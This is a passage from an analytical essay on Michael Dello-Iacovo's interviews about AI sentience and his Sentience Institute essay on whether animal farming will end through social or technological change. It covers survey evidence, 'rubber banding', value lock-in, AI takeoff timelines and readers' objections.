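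Dello-Iacovo raised the reverse case, an AI that is sentient but has learned in training to deny it. Schwitzgebel thought this was further off, but agreed that some companies would have a motive, since users feel no guilt about deleting a machine that says it has no feelings. This possibility also weakens his praise for ChatGPT, because a trained denial sounds the same whether it is true or false. It reflects the company's choices and is very little evidence about the machine. Users have to rely on the designers to know what they have built and to be honest about it.

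Dello-Iacovo also asked whether cruelty to machines that feel nothing, such as Alexa, might train people to treat each other badly. He recalled an experiment in which Darling let people grow attached to a robot and then asked them to take a hatchet to it. Schwitzgebel's answer was mostly about kindness and left the question of cruelty largely open. He saw nothing wrong with thanking a delivery robot for a burrito, but thought that jumping in front of a truck to save the robot would go too far. Gray had come closer to offering evidence when he mentioned the classic study in which children watched an adult punch an inflatable doll and then attacked it themselves, though this is only indirect evidence that such violence would carry over to people.

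Dello-Iacovo then raised an objection he had heard elsewhere, that years of treating lifelike machines as unfeeling could entrench the belief that no machine can feel. Schwitzgebel replied that if today's AIs looked like bland boxes of text, people would notice that a sentient one was different. This solution works only if nearly all companies keep their unfeeling machines bland, and the chatbot Replika already had an animated face.

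### Dello-Iacovo's own remarks

As host, Dello-Iacovo mostly asked questions. He gave his own views in passing, often tentatively, and didn't defend them at length. Talking to Metzinger, he distinguished sentience from consciousness, by which he meant a stream of thought. He said he wasn't sure, but could imagine that some insects feel pain without a stream of thought. His example of the opposite was Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who seems to think without anything feeling good or bad to him. By the standard Dello-Iacovo had given Sentientism, that suffering is what matters, such an insect would count morally and Data would not. Metzinger agreed that sentience doesn't require an inner monologue, and doubted that even mice have one.

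Dello-Iacovo suggested to Schwitzgebel that ants might collectively deserve consideration because there are so many of them, even if each has only a small chance of being sentient or is only slightly sentient. He said the same could apply to AIs. Schwitzgebel didn't necessarily disagree. By this reasoning, even very simple programs would be a moral concern if companies ran enough of them.

Dello-Iacovo told Wilks that he was "negative leaning in practice", meaning that he concentrates on reducing suffering because he thinks it tends to outweigh wellbeing in the universe. He offered no evidence that it does, and the claim doesn't commit him to the stronger view that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. In the same conversation he allowed that digital minds might be sentient "maybe even now to an extent". A year later, he told Schwitzgebel that theories of consciousness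 all seemed to rule out sentience almost entirely for existing systems.

Running for office had left him cynical about politicians, who he thought acted largely to keep their jobs. He concluded that advocates have to win over the public first. He took some encouragement from the institute's survey finding that 58 per cent of Americans supported a ban on developing sentience in AI, though he doubted that many would vote on the issue. He also hoped that preventing machine suffering would be easier than ending factory farming, because factory farming already exists and people are used to it. Metzinger liked the idea and hoped he was right. That advantage would disappear if businesses came to depend on sentient systems before anyone recognised them as sentient.

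Dello-Iacovo said that science fiction about space exploration and asteroid mining had led him to his doctorate. He told Gunkel that he had hoped the degree would give him credibility on ethical questions about space, but that space scientists had been very sceptical of some of his ideas.

He was most openly frustrated by the belief that natural things are better. He complained to Wilks about public distrust of genetically modified food and about the argument that eating meat is fine because it is natural. He said that when he asked people to compare a natural product with a chemically identical synthetic one, they didn't seem to believe the two could be identical. Wilks had seen the same reaction in research and thought worries about naturalness could also turn people against cultured meat.

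## His argument about how animal farming ends

Dello-Iacovo's main essay for Sentience Institute, *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* (2022), compares two ways animal farming might end. In the first, people come to care more about animals and stop farming them (social change). In the second, substitutes become cheaper or better than meat, milk and eggs, and the farms go out of business (technological change). Both would end the suffering of farmed animals, but people who gave up farming because they thought it wrong might later treat wild animals or sentient machines better than people who had merely switched to substitutes. He asks which route we are on, whether anyone can change it, and what each would mean for the far future.

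### Which route we are on

He offered a test for telling the routes apart. It compares removing half of the social actions that helped bring an event about with removing half of the technological ones. If removing the social actions would have been more likely to prevent the event, social change was the main driver. Nobody can run this test, and he admitted that it was imprecise. Many actions are also hard to classify. He cited Singapore's approval of chicken grown from cells as an example of technological change, but it was also a regulatory decision.

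His evidence that social change is slow comes from surveys of diet. In polls by the Vegetarian Resource Group, 3 to 4 per cent of American adults reported eating a vegetarian diet and 1 to 2 per cent a vegan one, with little change since 2000. Plant-based milk had 15 per cent of the milk market by 2018, and in 2021 sales of plant-based products grew about twice as fast as total food sales. He concluded that we are probably on the technological route, though he called this an overall impression from his experience in the field. Fast growth from a small base is weak evidence that a product will displace its rival. He also allowed that cultured meat might never be cheap or popular. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10 per cent chance that Britain would ban slaughterhouses by 2050.

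Polls about bans look much more hopeful for social change. He cited the institute's 2017 results, which found that 49 per cent of Americans supported a ban on factory farming, 47 per cent a ban on slaughterhouses and 33 per cent a ban on all animal farming. His colleagues Ladak and Anthis (2022) reported higher support in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, with 52.7 per cent for banning factory farming and 38.8 per cent for banning all animal farming.

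Rethink Priorities, a think tank that doubted these numbers, tested them with two surveys, described in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. In both, people read arguments for and against a ban on slaughterhouses before answering. In the first survey, 20.4 per cent supported the ban, but only 7.9 per cent did in a group that also had to explain their answers. In the second, larger survey, everyone had to explain their answers, and 15.7 per cent supported the ban. Dello-Iacovo reported all three figures but attributed only the lowest to the request for an explanation. The 15.7 per cent support in the second survey makes the effect of that request less certain than his summary implies.

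The two organisations' results differ partly because Sentience Institute left out people with no opinion. Counting them lowers its figure from 47 per cent to 43. The wording of the survey probably explains more of the gap. The institute chose not to reverse many of its statements, for fear of confusing people, so anyone inclined to agree with any statement would count as a supporter of a ban. In the same survey, 97 per cent agreed that eating animals is a personal choice. When other researchers repeated the slaughterhouse question, 27 per cent of those who backed a ban said they hadn't understood what it would mean for their own supply of meat.

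*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) has since reported data on 7,165 people from six waves, but repeating a question can't show what people mean by their answers. The lower figures are a better guide to a real vote because voters would hear from both sides.

Technology also affects attitudes. Dello-Iacovo cited psychological research in which eating animal products led people to see animals as having less of a mind, so people who switched to substitutes because of the price might come to think better of animals. *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (2020), by the institute's Jamie Harris, seems to conflict with this. Harris gave each of 1,502 Americans a short article about cultured meat, realistic plant-based meat, simpler plant-based food, or preventing traffic jams. People who read about either of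 the new meats were 0.17 points less opposed to animal farming, on a five-point scale, than the others.

Dello-Iacovo suggested that these readers might have felt animal farming would end without their help, or found the new foods unnatural. The two findings are compatible, since reading about a substitute is different from eating one regularly. The effect was small, and Harris measured it right after participants read a single article, partly with the questions about bans that Rethink Priorities distrusts.

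### Whether advocates can change the route

Advocates can choose how to end animal farming only if deliberate effort changes history, and Dello-Iacovo's main evidence that it does is the abolition of slavery. He cited MacAskill's argument that abolition might have come decades or centuries later, or never, without the Quakers' early campaigning. The historian Eric Williams argued instead that industrialisation ended British slavery by making it unprofitable. But Dello-Iacovo noted that the number of slaves and the output of each were still rising at abolition, which by one estimate cost Britain 5 per cent of its GDP. This is decent evidence that economics alone didn't end slavery. It is weaker evidence about farming because, as he pointed out, animals can't campaign for themselves as many oppressed people have.

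He thought that individuals usually affect only when something is invented. Joseph Swan had made a light bulb with a carbonised paper filament by 1860, so the world would probably have had good bulbs fairly soon even without Edison. If cultured meat is similar, donors who fund it bring it forward by a few years. By ordinary standards that matters a great deal, since about 70 billion chickens are raised and killed for food each year, according to the philosophers Browning and Veit in *Longtermism and Animals*. To a longtermist, a few years matter much less, unless something irreversible happens during them.

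The effects of a victory can also be lost. Dello-Iacovo called this "rubber banding", an idea he credited to Jacy Anthis, and distinguished two kinds. In position rubber banding, the gain disappears and the world returns to its earlier course. In slope rubber banding, the gain remains but further progress slows to its old pace. Suppose a campaign gets hens out of cages. If the industry puts them back within six years, the hens have had some better years but the campaign has no lasting effect. If the hens stay out but the campaign's influence on other countries fades, progress elsewhere is no faster than before.

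How much a campaign achieves can depend heavily on whether its gain lasts. In an example with invented numbers, not Dello-Iacovo's, a campaign makes the world 3 units better in year 3. If the gain fades evenly to zero by year 9, it adds 9 unit-years (half of 3 × 6). If it stays at 3, it adds 51 unit-years by year 20 (3 × 17) and 291 by year 100 (3 × 97). Making the gain permanent therefore adds 282 unit-years over the century. A law with a one-in-ten chance of doing so would add about 28 on average, roughly three times the 9 from the campaign alone.

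This is why Dello-Iacovo wanted advocates to get their gains written into law if reversals are likely. He thought this would be easier before a reversal than after one, partly because companies that have already gone cage-free have an interest in forcing their competitors to follow. The calculation overstates the benefit of a law if the hens would have left their cages in year 15 anyway, because the campaign's gain then ends that year, at 36 unit-years, however long the law stays in force.

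He thought reversals looked uncommon, since most extensions of the vote have lasted. In a footnote he warned that this impression might be misleading, because people mostly remember the victories that are still in place. One of his counterexamples, which also shows the limits of law, is the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling it had made 49 years earlier.

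Value lock-in is the opposite danger, an event after which the world becomes very hard or impossible to change. Dello-Iacovo also applied the term to laws and to new technologies, since people rarely forget how to make something. His most extreme case, which reflects his training in space science, is self-copying probes that could spread settlements from star to star. People on Earth might have no way to change what the settlers did. If the settlers took animal farming with them, or turned bare planets into wildernesses where animals suffer, the harm could continue almost indefinitely, so the values people hold just before such an event would matter enormously.

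### What each route would leave behind

Moral spillover is the tendency of concern for one group to carry over to another. Dello-Iacovo expected social change to produce more of it than technology would, because someone who rejects animal farming on moral grounds has accepted a reason that also applies to other beings. He also worried that ending farming through technology would teach people to wait for a painless solution to every moral problem, when some may not have one.

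Technology can even make a problem worse, as his example of whaling shows. The sociologist Richard York disputes the seemingly obvious idea that fossil fuels saved whales by replacing whale oil. He argues that modern technology made it cheaper to hunt and transport whales, while the industry found new uses for the oil, such as margarine. York says whaling declined only after it had devastated the whale population. Farmers breed their animals, so farming has no such limit. York's argument is a good warning against assuming that a substitute will displace the original, but it doesn't show that moral campaigning works better. The 1986 international moratorium on whaling is better evidence for that, although Japan never really stopped.

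Dello-Iacovo also thought that a society which gave up animal farming for ethical reasons would be less likely to return to it. He cited a survey in which 27 per cent of former vegetarians and vegans gave animal protection as a motive, compared with 68 per cent of current ones. For health, the figures were much closer, at 58 and 69 per cent, which fits his view that health is a weak reason to stay vegetarian. But the figures for the environment were 22 and 59 per cent, a gap nearly as large as for animal protection, so the survey doesn't support his further claim that ethical motives outlast environmental ones. He also recognised that some current vegetarians may have found their ethical reasons after changing their diet.

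Spillover from social change could be harmful too. People who learn that we should leave animals alone might stop farming them but also refuse to help wild animals that are starving or diseased. Dello-Iacovo thought a message about suffering would carry over better to wild animals, though it might encourage clumsy interference in ecosystems. He also considered whether countries that had given up animal farming might come into conflict with those that hadn't, but found little evidence for this. He thought even the violence over cows between Hindus and Muslims in India mostly expressed existing hostility.

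### Before or after an AI takeoff

Dello-Iacovo then considered an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI's abilities that could transform the world. If the AI ends up aligned with human values and animal farming ends before the takeoff, the way farming ended may affect which values the AI learns. A public that gave up animal farming out of concern for animals would pass on more of that concern than one that switched to something cheaper, so this case favours social change. If the takeoff comes first, the aligned AI learns the values of a society that still farms animals and may help it farm them more efficiently, which favours ending animal farming as soon as possible by any route. He added that if the AI is misaligned, the route may make little difference.

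The two cases conflict if social change leads to better values but technology would end farming sooner. A rough way to compare the two routes is to multiply the value of each outcome by the chance of reaching it before the takeoff. If social change would produce values twice as good, it is the better choice if its chance of finishing in time is more than half that of technology. This comparison underestimates social change, though, because it ignores partial progress. A campaign that has persuaded a third of the public has already changed the values an AI might learn, while a cultured steak that is still too expensive has changed very little.

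In 2022 Dello-Iacovo wrote that a takeoff was likely by 2100. By 2025 many animal advocates were considering much earlier dates. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) expected little about the world to be the same by about 2035. They suggested a simple rule: advocates should ignore any benefit more than ten years away unless they have a specific reason to think it will survive the change. In the invented example above, the lasting gain has added only 21 unit-years by year 10, so under this rule permanence adds 12 extra unit-years instead of 282.

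Both of Dello-Iacovo's routes may be too slow. Hazo (2025) pointed out in *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* that nobody was yet making cultured meat on an industrial scale and that new laws often take years to come into force. Installing stunning machines in slaughterhouses helps animals almost immediately but doesn't end animal farming.

AI might speed up the technology. Lewis Bollard, who writes a newsletter on farm animal welfare, argued in *What could AI mean for animals?* that animals' bodies limit how efficient factory farming can become, while food made from cells has far more room to improve. Hazo doubted that AI could transform the economics of this food much earlier than it transformed everything else. If Hazo is right, technology would lose its main advantage in Dello-Iacovo's argument, because it would arrive with the takeoff instead of before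 it.

Jamie Harris, by then working partly on AI safety, still wanted some advocates to aim for the long term. In *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Harris (2025) accepted that focusing on immediate results was reasonable, but worried that it would make abolishing factory farming before transformative AI less likely. He thought the long-term effects of abolition mattered far more than a few years of reduced suffering, though he conceded that the work might achieve nothing. He also discussed influencing AI more directly, for example by adding concern for animals to its training data or to the written principles that guide it, which could be much faster than persuading the public. Lizka and West were less sure this would last or even help. An AI with fixed ideas about how to treat farmed animals might keep farming going after people no longer needed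 it.

They also doubted that McDonald's would keep a promise about cage-free eggs in an economy transformed by AI. Bollard objected in the comments that people might still want cheap food from familiar brands, and that such futures were too likely to ignore. West replied that companies had already felt justified in abandoning their pledges when egg prices rose by about 40 per cent. Lizka and West thought parts of American law were unusually likely to survive, which supports Dello-Iacovo's preference for legislation. But bad laws could survive too, such as one that instructs the US Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, which could keep farms in business even if nobody wanted the meat.

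Shorter timelines make it less likely that either route will end farming in time, so more depends on the values people and AI systems hold when the change comes. Browning and Veit also think that changing attitudes is among the most promising ways to help animals in the far future. They warn that neglecting animals now could lock in human-centred values that later exclude sentient machines. Horta and Rozas (2024) likewise argue in *Animals and Longtermism* that longtermists should care about the future of all sentient beings, because indifference could lead people to use more animals and treat them worse.

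Lizka and West expect some new technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen, and suggest that long-term work focus on wild animals. If they are right, advocates have little influence over whether animal farming ends, but Dello-Iacovo's question about which values will persist afterward is still open.

### A reader's objections

Dello-Iacovo wrote that his arguments had "slightly updated" him towards thinking that social change would have better long-term results, and that the choice of route was an important part of strategy.

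He also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader praised it but found some of the reasoning sloppy. The reader doubted that the end of factory farming could set a precedent the way a court ruling does, because politicians and shoppers don't make decisions by looking back at whale oil or the slave trade. This is a good objection to the word "precedent" but a weaker one to the idea behind it, because concern could carry over through laws, organisations and habits of thought without anyone consulting history. Still, most of the essay's case for social change depends on concern for farmed animals spreading to wild animals or machines, and it offers little direct evidence that this happens.

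The reader also thought the graphs of rubber banding were useful for thinking but had no predictive power, because moral value can't be reduced to one number. Dello-Iacovo had already called his examples oversimplified, but that doesn't fully answer the objection. His main comparison is between two worlds that have both stopped farming animals but differ in their attitudes, and a single line can't show that difference unless someone first decides how much attitudes are worth. He had also declined to count the growth of factory farming as a reversal of the gains from the industrial revolution, because the harms and the gains were on "different axes".

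The reader's last main complaint was that several of Dello-Iacovo's suggestions for future research were about how much something matters. The reader wanted questions that a study could answer, such as how much effect one thing has on another. Harris's experiment answered a question of this kind by measuring how a particular article changed people's answers to particular questions. The reader also asked how anyone could separate social from technological change when people act from mixed motives. Dello-Iacovo's test partly avoids this problem by comparing actions instead of motives, but nobody can observe what would have happened without some of those actions.

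Dello-Iacovo thanked the reader and said he hadn't had time to write a proper response, but would try to use the feedback in his future work.
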